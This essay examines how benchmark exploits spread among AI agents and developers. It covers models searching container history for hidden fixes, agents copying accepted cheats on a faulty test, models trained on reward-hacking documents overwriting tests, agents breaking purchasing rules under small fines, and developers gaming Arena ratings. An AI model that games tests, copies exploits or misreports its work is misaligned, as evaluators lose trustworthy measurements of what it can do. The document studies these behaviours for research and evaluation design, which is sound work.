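Models also search for answers when there are none to find. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models from six developers 20 tasks from large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM) and ran every model three times on each task. Gui had removed all later commits and blocked the network, but nearly all the models still looked for the answer. They usually tried to solve the problem first and searched the commit history when they got stuck. If that failed, some searched the rest of the container for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

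Gui picked tasks hard enough to provoke this behavior, so the results do not show how often it happens in an ordinary evaluation. Some of the actions Gui counts, such as listing installed packages, could also be normal troubleshooting. But the models came from competing companies, and many of them ran similar sequences of commands when given the same harness and instructions, so they evidently did not need to learn the behavior from another entrant.

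None of these studies shows one entrant taking the history exploit from another's submission, as people did with caches in Parameter Golf. Such copying would be hard to detect, because an agent would leave much the same commands in its logs whether its submitter had read about the trick or the agent had worked it out itself. Where the cause is known, it involves old images, partial repairs or a repair that nobody applied to a related benchmark. In each case, the models still had to find the fix themselves.

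### What agents and people learn from write-ups

A public write-up can give away the solution to a task or describe a flaw in the test. A published solution helps an agent during a run. Cybench's puzzles come from past hacking competitions, and competitors and organisers usually post their solutions afterwards. The few successful agents in CAISI's logs had found those posts. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* reports 16 such cases in 464 successful traces, or about 3.4%.

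The people who posted the solutions had no part in the AI benchmark and were following a custom of their field. Benchmark maintainers can hardly ask them to stop. Maintainers can restrict web access, but agents often need the web to install software, which is why CAISI had left it open on SWE-bench Verified. Agents can also find solutions in copies of a benchmark. One agent in Cursor's runs found a web page that mirrored SWE-bench, with the hidden tests and the reference fix.

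A write-up about a flaw spreads an exploit more slowly, because somebody has to read it and apply it. For example, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) started from the public report about IQuest-Coder and built a different exploit for SWE-bench. The harness trusted test results from a container the agent could alter, so the exploit would pass almost all the tasks without fixing anything. This work was part of an audit, but a dishonest entrant could have done the same.

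Publicity also spread the fix. LogicStar, an automated software maintenance company, rebuilt the SWE-bench images in September 2025 to save space. It rejected the simplest design because that would have left future commits in the history, and LogicStar notes that agents had already exploited these. Epoch AI had knowingly kept future commits in its July images, but it upgraded its set-up in February 2026. Its *SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that removes future commits and blocks the network.

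The public record on the history flaw includes several cases of evaluators who read about the problem and fixed it, but none of an entrant who read about it and used it. This comparison overstates the case for publication, because evaluators like to announce repairs and an entrant who copied an exploit would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Spread through training

Developers can also carry an exploit into a model through training, most directly by training on the test itself. In July 2026, a developer that had trained a model on reworded questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, said it had followed another company's practice. Developers often check for contamination by searching the training data for exact matches with the test, but such a search misses reworded questions.

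If the developer's explanation is true, the exploit had passed from one company to another as a working method. Outsiders could not have traced it, because leaderboard submissions don't include training data. But the developer has an obvious reason to present its conduct as common practice, so its statement is weak evidence about the other company.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a habit instead of particular answers. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. Developers often build these tasks from old software bugs, as benchmark makers do, so the tasks can contain the same leaks. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports an early training run on a set of tasks called CodeWorld, in which models recovered the reference solution from their surroundings in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Until the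 researchers removed the leaks, much of the training rewarded models for finding the existing solution.

Gui believes that this is how today's models came to search for fixes. That would explain why models from different companies behaved alike in containers with no leak. If so, a flaw in one company's private training tasks could also raise its model's score on any public benchmark with a similar flaw. Gui's experiment can't confirm the explanation, because it compared finished models whose training tasks are mostly secret, and a model that had only learned to be persistent might search in the same places. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one on leaky tasks and one on clean ones, and compare what they do in a sealed container.

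Even text about exploits may affect the models trained on it. Language models learn from large collections of web pages, which include bug reports, news stories and research papers on reward hacking. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model write two sets of fictional documents, then trained models on one set or the other. One set described Claude as a model that often engages in reward hacking, and the other described it as one that never does. Neither set contained worked examples of the behavior.

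Models trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude became more sycophantic, and on coding tasks they occasionally tried to overwrite the tests. Models trained on the opposite documents showed no change or did these things less. Further training of the kind companies use to turn a raw language model into an assistant removed the most serious behavior, including overwriting tests, but some milder effects remained.

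Publishing a benchmark exploit may make models trained on the reports more inclined to cheat, though nobody has measured this effect for a real disclosure. Software vendors who publish a security flaw do not face this risk, because repeated exposure to the announcement does not make attackers more inclined to attack. Hu and colleagues trained a model on concentrated text about its own behavior, whereas a report on a faulty container is a tiny part of a training set and is mostly about the container. Their results suggest that the description of the model matters more than the technical detail. A report that explains what was wrong with the harness may therefore carry less risk than a news story that presents cheating as typical of a particular model.

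## Why do people and AI agents copy exploits?

An entrant who learns of an exploit still has to decide whether to use it. In Parameter Golf, some entrants adopted the n-gram cache within hours while others kept to neural models. Entrants may copy an exploit because they benefit from it, because enough others already have, or because seeing others use it suggests that it is allowed. These explanations come from economics and sociology, and experiments published in 2026 allow a partial test of them on AI agents.

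### When exploiting pays

Suppose two equally good entrants compete for a prize worth *V*. If both or neither use the exploit, each wins half the time. If only one uses it, that entrant wins with probability *w*, greater than one half. The platform catches an exploiter with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*, such as a ban or public embarrassment, so the expected penalty is *qF*. For simplicity, assume that an exploiter who is caught receives the penalty but keeps the prize.

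If the rival is honest, an honest entrant expects *V*/2 and an exploiting entrant expects *wV* − *qF*, so exploiting is better when *qF* < (*w* − 1/2)*V*. If the rival exploits, an honest entrant expects (1 − *w*)*V* and an exploiting entrant expects *V*/2 − *qF*, which gives the same condition. When that condition holds, exploiting is the better choice whatever the rival does.

With *V* = 100, *w* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1 and *F* = 200, the expected penalty is 20 and the gain from exploiting is 40. The table shows what an entrant can expect.

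| | Rival is honest | Rival exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant is honest | 50 | 10 |
| Entrant exploits | 70 | 30 |

Both entrants exploit and net 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had stayed honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma. To make honesty the better choice, the platform would have to raise *q* above 0.2 or *F* above 400. Exploiting would still be the better choice if the platform also took the prize from caught exploiters. If the prize passes to the rival (unless the platform catches both), exploiting is worth 61 against 50 for honesty when the rival is honest, and 29.5 against 19 when the rival exploits.

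Entrants also have to find the exploit. If the search lowers an entrant's payoff by *k*, the exploit is worth using only when *qF* + *k* < (*w* − 1/2)*V*. With *k* = 30 in the example, the left side is 50 and the gain is still 40, so both entrants stay honest. A public description of the exploit brings *k* close to zero. Both entrants then use it, and each ends up 20 worse off than before the disclosure. In Parameter Golf, entrants published their code, so once one of them used a trick, the others didn't have to search for it.

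Disclosure can also raise *q*, because reviewers learn what to look for. If *q* rises above 0.2 in the example, honesty is again the better strategy. The outcome depends on whether reviewers or rivals act on the disclosure first.

The example has only two entrants. In a large contest with a single prize, the incentive to use the exploit weakens as more entrants use it. If only exploiters can win and *m* entrants exploit, each has an expected gain of 100/*m* − 20. That gain reaches zero at five exploiters, so a sixth would expect to lose by joining. More entrants could adopt the exploit on a leaderboard where second or tenth place also has marketing value for a developer.

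### Favourites and underdogs

Economists had studied the same problem in sport. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) models two athletes who decide secretly and at the same time whether to take a drug. Earlier writers had treated doping as a prisoner's dilemma, but Berentsen showed that this holds only if the athletes have equal chances of winning. The model's cost of doping includes money, health risks and dislike of cheating, and it corresponds to *qF* + *k* above.

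Suppose the favourite wins 80% of races when both competitors are clean or both dope, and a competitor who dopes alone always wins. Doping raises the underdog's chance of winning from 20% to 100% against a clean favourite, but only from zero to 20% against a doped one. It raises the favourite's chance from 80% to 100% against a clean underdog, and from zero to 80% against a doped one. If doping costs 45% of the prize, the underdog wants to dope only when the favourite is clean, and the favourite wants to dope only when the underdog does.

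Whatever the two athletes choose here, one of them would gain by switching, so each does best to be unpredictable. Berentsen's formulas give a 58% chance that the favourite dopes and a 42% chance that the underdog does. The favourite then wins about 73% of the time, less often than in clean races. By the same reasoning, the developer of the best model may use an exploit to keep a rank it would have held if everyone had been honest.

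Larger prizes and more effective drugs both make a clean contest harder to maintain in the model. Penalties can also give an underdog with no chance of beating the favourite a new reason to dope, because the underdog could win if a test disqualified the favourite. Clean athletes sometimes test positive too, so a very heavy penalty for everyone could keep weak but honest athletes from entering. Berentsen found that punishing a doped winner more heavily than a doped loser avoids this problem and can keep the contest clean with fewer tests. A leaderboard could similarly reserve its heaviest penalties for entries at the top.

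### Joining once enough others have

The chance that a platform catches an exploiter may depend on how many exploiters there are. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of a riot, where each person's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. A person's threshold is the share of the group that would have to join before that person did, the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

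A platform with few reviewers can create thresholds in the same way. Suppose it can catch only five exploiters, however many there are, and the penalty is again 200. With ten exploiters, *q* is 0.5 and the expected penalty is 100. With 25, *q* is 0.2 and the expected penalty is 40. An entrant who stands to gain 40 would hold back while there were fewer than 25 exploiters and join once there were more. The first exploiters would have to be entrants with more to gain or less to lose.

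Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. In general, if *G*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold, as a share of the crowd, is *x* or lower, and a share *r* has joined so far, the share in the next period is *G*(*r*). The riot stops growing when *G*(*r*) = *r*.

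The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that inferring people's dispositions from a group's behavior is risky. A leaderboard full of exploits is therefore weak evidence that its entrants were unusually dishonest. The example also suggests why a quick ruling on the first few entries can matter so much, since removing one early user may leave nobody else willing to use the exploit next.

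### Taking other people's use as permission

Entrants may also copy a trick because they believe it is allowed. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) showed that people who decide one after another can have good reason to follow others and disregard their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) called this an informational cascade. The term is narrower than "imitation cascade", in which entrants may copy for any reason.

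Suppose a trick is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and an entrant who studies the rules gets the right answer two thirds of the time. The first two entrants read the rules as allowing the trick and use it. The third reads them as forbidding it, but can infer from the others' behavior that they both read the rules the other way. With two readings against one, the chance that the trick is allowed is two thirds, so the third entrant copies it. The fourth sees three users, but the third would have used the trick regardless of its own reading. The fourth therefore has no more information than the third had, and copies too. If the trick is forbidden, the first two entrants will both misread the rules one time in nine, and everyone after them will copy the trick.

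Many users can therefore depend on the judgement of two people, which is why Bikhchandani and colleagues could use cascades to explain the fragility of mass behavior. A clear ruling should end a cascade quickly, because the copiers never wanted to break the rules. An organiser's mark of acceptance should prolong it, because that mark is stronger evidence than a rival's guess. The Parameter Golf entrant who called RoyiRa's technique legal a day after OpenAI disallowed it may have made this kind of inference.

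### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what should happen when one feature of a contest changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | If incentives drive copying | If thresholds do | If information cascades do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalty | Copying falls | Copying falls, perhaps abruptly | Little change while entrants believe the trick is allowed |
| More visible users | Little change | Copying keeps rising | Copying rises with the first few users, then levels off |
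| Ruling that the trick is forbidden, with no penalty | Little change | Little change | Copying stops |

These features rarely change separately. A ruling usually makes a penalty more likely, and when more people use an exploit, each of them can be harder to catch.

Often the only evidence of why an exploit spread is a count of its users over time. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) shows which explanations such counts can rule out. If everyone already has a reason to adopt and people differ only in how long they take, new adoptions are most frequent at the start and then decline. The incentive model would predict this pattern after a sudden disclosure. If people adopt when they meet a user, adoption cannot speed up once half of them have adopted. It can still speed up after that point if each person adopts when the share of users reaches their own threshold.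 If people wait to see how well something works for earlier users, adoption slows at first, though it may speed up later.

Young warned that these patterns cannot identify a single explanation. The analysis assumes a large population whose members meet at random. A gradual outside change, such as a falling price, could produce almost any curve, and so could a gradual fall in *k*. *Innovation diffusion in time and space* (Kandler and Steele, 2009) also found that a typical adoption curve can fit either social learning or differences in people's thresholds. The main wave in Parameter Golf lasted about three days and is recorded only in partial lists, so the shape of its curve would do little to show why people copied. Experiments can help separate the explanations because they can change one feature at a time.

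### Teams of AI agents with a faulty test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent was one working session of a model, counted again in every round. The agents had to solve programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

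In most team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it failed. The record could therefore show a cheat as accepted and an honest solution as rejected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the single agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it. The first agents to cheat therefore needed no example to copy, only knowledge of how the system would judge their work.

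Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures seem to come from live teams, where the problem itself may have influenced both the record and the agents who read it. A problem that tempted nobody in the first round would leave an honest record and probably tempt few agents later. Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by setting the number of accepted cheats in each record.

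| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, the rise is from 44% to 96%, which is still large, but the contrast between 4% and 94% overstates the example's effect. The first accepted cheat also had far more effect than the next two together. That fits an information cascade, but it also fits a threshold model if most agents need to see only one other user, so this result alone cannot separate the two.

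### Permission or method?

Vaid suggests two reasons why an accepted cheat might spread. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would resemble an information cascade. Or the code may show agents a method that works, which would lower *k*, the effort needed to find the exploit.

To test the effect of permission, Vaid showed agents the same cheat but changed how the record described it. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When Vaid added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating teammate had received a penalty, 68% still copied it. The drop may be due to the lost permission, the threat of punishment or both.

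Other changes to the record had smaller effects on gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments. In one comparison, 81 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat. The number fell to 74 without the labels, and to 68 without the sentence about how acceptance worked. Most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic label marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels instead, it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated. If agents had cheated only because they misunderstood the rules, these rejections should have stopped far more of them.

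Having a working method also matters, but it does not explain all of the copying. When Vaid gave single agents a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, a much smaller increase than an accepted cheat produced in a team record. Telling agents that the code came from a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no further difference in that experiment, which is some evidence against the permission explanation. The form of the example may also matter, since agents in another experiment copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters.

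Some models responded more strongly to official information. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to copy. Vaid relies more on the experiments with labels, because a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it.

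### New tasks, networks and warnings

Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next one in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. The effect seems to depend mostly on what remains in the conversation. Leaderboard submissions usually come from separate runs, so this carry-over matters less there unless an entrant's agent keeps a memory between attempts.

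Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the evidence that a cheat spreads through a network comes from only one problem.

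Exploits may also have spread partly because agents saw honest attempts fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while no agents cheated when the record was empty. A public leaderboard could have a similar effect if honest entries seem stuck at the bottom.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a message in the team chat named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labelled as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note that an honest agent left in the record, rather than in the chat, had almost no effect. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them.

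### Claude Opus 5.5 and the limits of the experiments

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It evidently detected the fault, so its honesty is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill. Every OpenAI model in the study and two small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

The evidence is narrower than the number of agents suggests. About 80% of the agents were sessions of gpt-5.6-luna, and most experiments used no more than 17 programming problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how agents respond to a cheat but provide little evidence of how often a first cheat appears in ordinary use. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents shared cheats and cited their peers' behavior as a reason to continue. However, Anderson (2026) notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent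 Safety Incidents* that the agents exposed to this were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

The task also differs from most leaderboards because no honest program could pass the faulty test, so an agent had to choose between cheating and visible failure. Honest entrants to a leaderboard can usually earn some score, even if an exploit would earn a higher one. The agents were also teammates who were not competing for a prize, so the experiments do not test the competition in the incentive model.

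### Do other experiments agree?

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models with a flawed grader until the models learned to exploit it. They then gave 14 other models samples of these models' code as reference material for different problems. They counted a submission as an exploit only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed grader and failed a stricter one.

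Exploits spread from small models to much more capable ones, but the models ranked in almost the reverse of Vaid's order. The table shows the results when each model saw ten samples from a source that disguised its exploit as ordinary test set-up. The last column covers only tasks where the model failed on its first attempt and received feedback from the grader.

| Model | Used the exploit on the first attempt | Used it after a failed first attempt |
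|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

In Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 almost never copied exploits on the first attempt but did so more often on later ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 copied readily. Opus 5 was much less likely to copy on the first attempt, which may reflect a change in training. The later Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's study. The two studies used different models, prompts and exploits, so neither supports a general ranking of developers.

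The exploit's appearance affected how often Opus 4.7 copied it. A second source model ended the test run early, which looked unrelated to solving the problem. With ten samples from that source, Opus 4.7 used the exploit in 19% of first attempts instead of 85%. A trick that looks like normal engineering may be easier to mistake for an accepted practice.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit will spread without its original source. Suppose each agent sees *n* pieces of code that passed the grader. Let θ be the chance that an agent uses the exploit when exactly one of the *n* pieces contains it, and let *u* be the agent's chance of passing when none of them contains it. While exploits are rare, their share of passing code multiplies at each step by *R* = *n*θ/*u*. Exploits spread if *R* is above 1 and die out if it is below. For example, if *n* is 5 and θ is 0.06, *R* is about 0.33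 for an agent that passes 90% of the time without the exploit and 1.5 for one that passes 20% of the time.

Exploits are therefore most likely to spread on tests that are too hard for most honest entries. On problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro found difficult, its use of the exploit grew from one agent to the next, and the code comments contained increasingly persuasive justifications for it. But when an agent had to combine the work of several others, it almost never kept the exploit if an honest candidate had also passed. Vaid's agents never had an honest solution that passed, which is another reason to expect a copying rate below 94% on a test that honest programs can pass.

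### How agents respond to penalties

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested penalties more directly, though in a different setting. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation on large purchases, in its strictest wording, required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Under the strictest wording, with no penalty mentioned, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

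Mentioning a small penalty made several models comply less often. When the instructions said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. The fine equalled the saving, so breaking the rule made financial sense unless an audit was certain. Compliance returned to 100% when the instructions described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because lateness had become something they could pay for.

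This limits the incentive model, which assumes that every entrant weighs *qF* against the gain. Some agents start doing so only when they learn *q* and *F*, so a platform that announces a weak penalty could end up with more exploiters than one that only forbids the exploit. The effect varied by AI model, and five of the twelve still complied every time after learning of the small fine.

News about other companies also changed behavior. Under a softer version of the rule with a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% with news that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit clearly reduced compliance in only two models. Each condition had at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but the effect on Grok is far too large to be chance. For such models, one visible case of enforcement may deter more than a stated penalty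 that no platform has visibly applied.

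## What happened when developers learned to game Chatbot Arena?

Developers on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, see little of each other's entries beyond names and ratings, whereas entrants in Parameter Golf could copy an exploit from a rival's code. Developers and outsiders have still found ways to raise a model's rating on Arena without improving the model. The best-documented method is to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best version's score.

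### From votes to ratings

Besides choosing the better answer, a visitor to the arena can vote for a tie or mark both answers as bad. The platform picks the two models, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so visitors cannot simply call up a favourite. It reports the strengths it estimates from the votes as ratings on a logarithmic scale. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula. If two models have ratings *r* and *s*, the chance that the first beats the second is

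1 / (1 + 10^((*s* − *r*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 20 points gives about 53%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

The top models have similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li et al., 2026) reports that the first-place model won 58% of its votes against the model in 20th place. That corresponds to a rating gap of 56 points, or about three points per place.

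Chance can easily move a rating by more than that. For a model that wins about half of its *n* votes, the rating has a standard deviation of roughly 347/√*n* points. This is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, and 3.5 points after 10,000. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a finding that dropping 0.003% of the arena's votes can change which model comes first.

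The formula is only approximate. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can enter unreleased models in the arena under code names, see their ratings privately, and then decide which one to release. If it publishes only the version with the highest rating, that rating will on average be too high.

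Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance makes their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, as it would after about 1,200 votes each. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top version's rating would be about 15 points too high. With 27 versions, it would be about 20 points too high. A rival with one equally good model would then have a one in 28 chance of finishing ahead, and a rival with a model 20 points better would finish ahead only about half the time.

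Votes cast after the choice do not have this bias. If the platform combines the winner's 1,200 test votes with 1,200 fresh ones, the excess falls from 20 points to 10, and with 10,800 fresh votes it falls to 2.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that some developers were testing on this scale. They analysed two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, and from January to March 2025 they also collected battles from the live site to look for unreleased models. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the separate arena for images. They could not see the ratings of the hidden versions, so they could not calculate how much Meta or Google had gained. Cohere, which led the research, has its own models on the leaderboard.

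"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the effect of multiple submissions with Cohere's own models. In March 2025, the researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the platform. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was normal statistical noise. This is correct, since with margins of about 21 points either way, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a developer can still benefit from this noise by publishing only the better result.

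The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates it, but the paper's summary gives about 100 points from ten versions, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated ratings varied, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible if all the versions are equally good.

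But real versions usually differ. Suppose that, in addition to the noise, their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 would then score about 28 points above the average, half of it from luck and half from a real advantage with voters. Fresh votes would remove only the part due to luck. LMArena considers the real advantage a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will choose whichever version best suits the arena's visitors, even if it is no better elsewhere.

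It is not known which developer first tested several versions privately and kept only the best. Singh and colleagues suspect this was already happening in 2024. A version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November that year, OpenAI overtook it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini regained the lead the next day. This is weak evidence, since a company may have two models ready for other reasons. Private testing itself was certainly common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models. But a single test is harmless, and the count does not show how many developers chose the best of several versions.

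### What the platform changed

Singh and colleagues asked the platform to publish every result, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. The platform did neither. Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets every developer test several versions before release, subject to capacity, receive the results privately, and withdraw versions.

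To address selection bias, LMArena has labeled some scores "preliminary" since 18 September 2025. The label applies if a model was in the arena anonymously before its release, and LMArena removes the label after enough fresh votes. LMArena originally planned to label only the scores of models from developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The final rule covers more models but has no stated vote threshold.

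No later audit like that of Singh and colleagues seems to exist, so the number of private versions in 2026 is unknown. The platform now has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Arena has sold performance analyses to AI developers and other companies since September 2025. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Neither the sales nor the valuation is evidence that customers get better ranks.

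Hays and colleagues studied a related exploit that needs no private testing. A developer openly enters near-identical copies of one model, and each copy collects its own votes, so each has its own chance of a lucky rating. In simulations based on Arena data, one or a few copies were enough to improve some models' ranks substantially. The study did not examine whether developers do this. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records at least five dated versions of Amazon's Nova Experimental Chat between October 2025 and March 2026, but normal development could also explain them.

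As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had named one of its two identical copies as the better one before seeing any votes. If that copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, it would keep its 1069. If the scores were reversed, both would get 1052. The named copy gets its own score in both cases, so Cohere would gain nothing by entering the second copy.

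### Writing for voters' taste

Visitors vote for the answer they prefer, which may not be the more accurate one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of voting, which rewards answers that seem helpful but does little to ensure that they are correct or honest. A developer can therefore gain votes with longer answers, more formatting or a flattering tone.

The clearest case is Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick of April 2025. According to Surge AI, a data vendor with a commercial interest in the matter, the model gave a bulleted list of options instead of an answer when asked what time it was. The platform published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version of Maverick to the arena and updated its policies. Willison quotes the platform's statement that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

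Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That does not prove the voters wrong, because careful judges often disagree too. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on criteria such as reasoning and writing style. The students' agreement was at most 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement.

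It is hard to say who first tuned a chatbot to please Arena voters or who copied whom, because developers routinely train chatbots on human preferences. There are signs that Meta was not alone. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, became suspicious when a Gemini model led the arena by a wide margin but did worse than others in his own use. The Decoder reports that he also noticed that small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top. These are one user's impressions, and they could also reflect a difference between his needs and most visitors'.

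Developers can also learn voters' taste from the arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of arena conversations and other material. Raising the arena's share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tests showed little benefit. LMArena disputes that this shows a gain on the arena itself, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its scores have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. LMArena's objection is still reasonable, because a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on arena-style prompts.

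The platform's main defence is style control, which was in use before the Llama 4 episode. It adds terms for length and formatting to the rating formula and estimates their effect from all the votes. Suppose a model beats a rival 57% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 points, but always writes longer answers. If the extra length adds an estimated 20 points, the model gets credit for only 30.

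Correcting for style works only for features that the platform can measure, and flattery is harder to measure than the number of headings. Length can also reflect useful detail, in which case the correction unfairly lowers the model's score. In August 2025 the platform went back to the formula without the correction for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes there differently from ordinary chat.

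In May 2026 Arena used the same approach against two other biases. It had begun to insert battles into ordinary one-model chats, and found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. A month later it launched a leaderboard that ranks agents partly by users' behavior, such as whether they download a file. One of its measures checked whether a model corrected a mistake when a user pointed it out. Models that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and Arena changed the measure in September.

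### Rigging the votes

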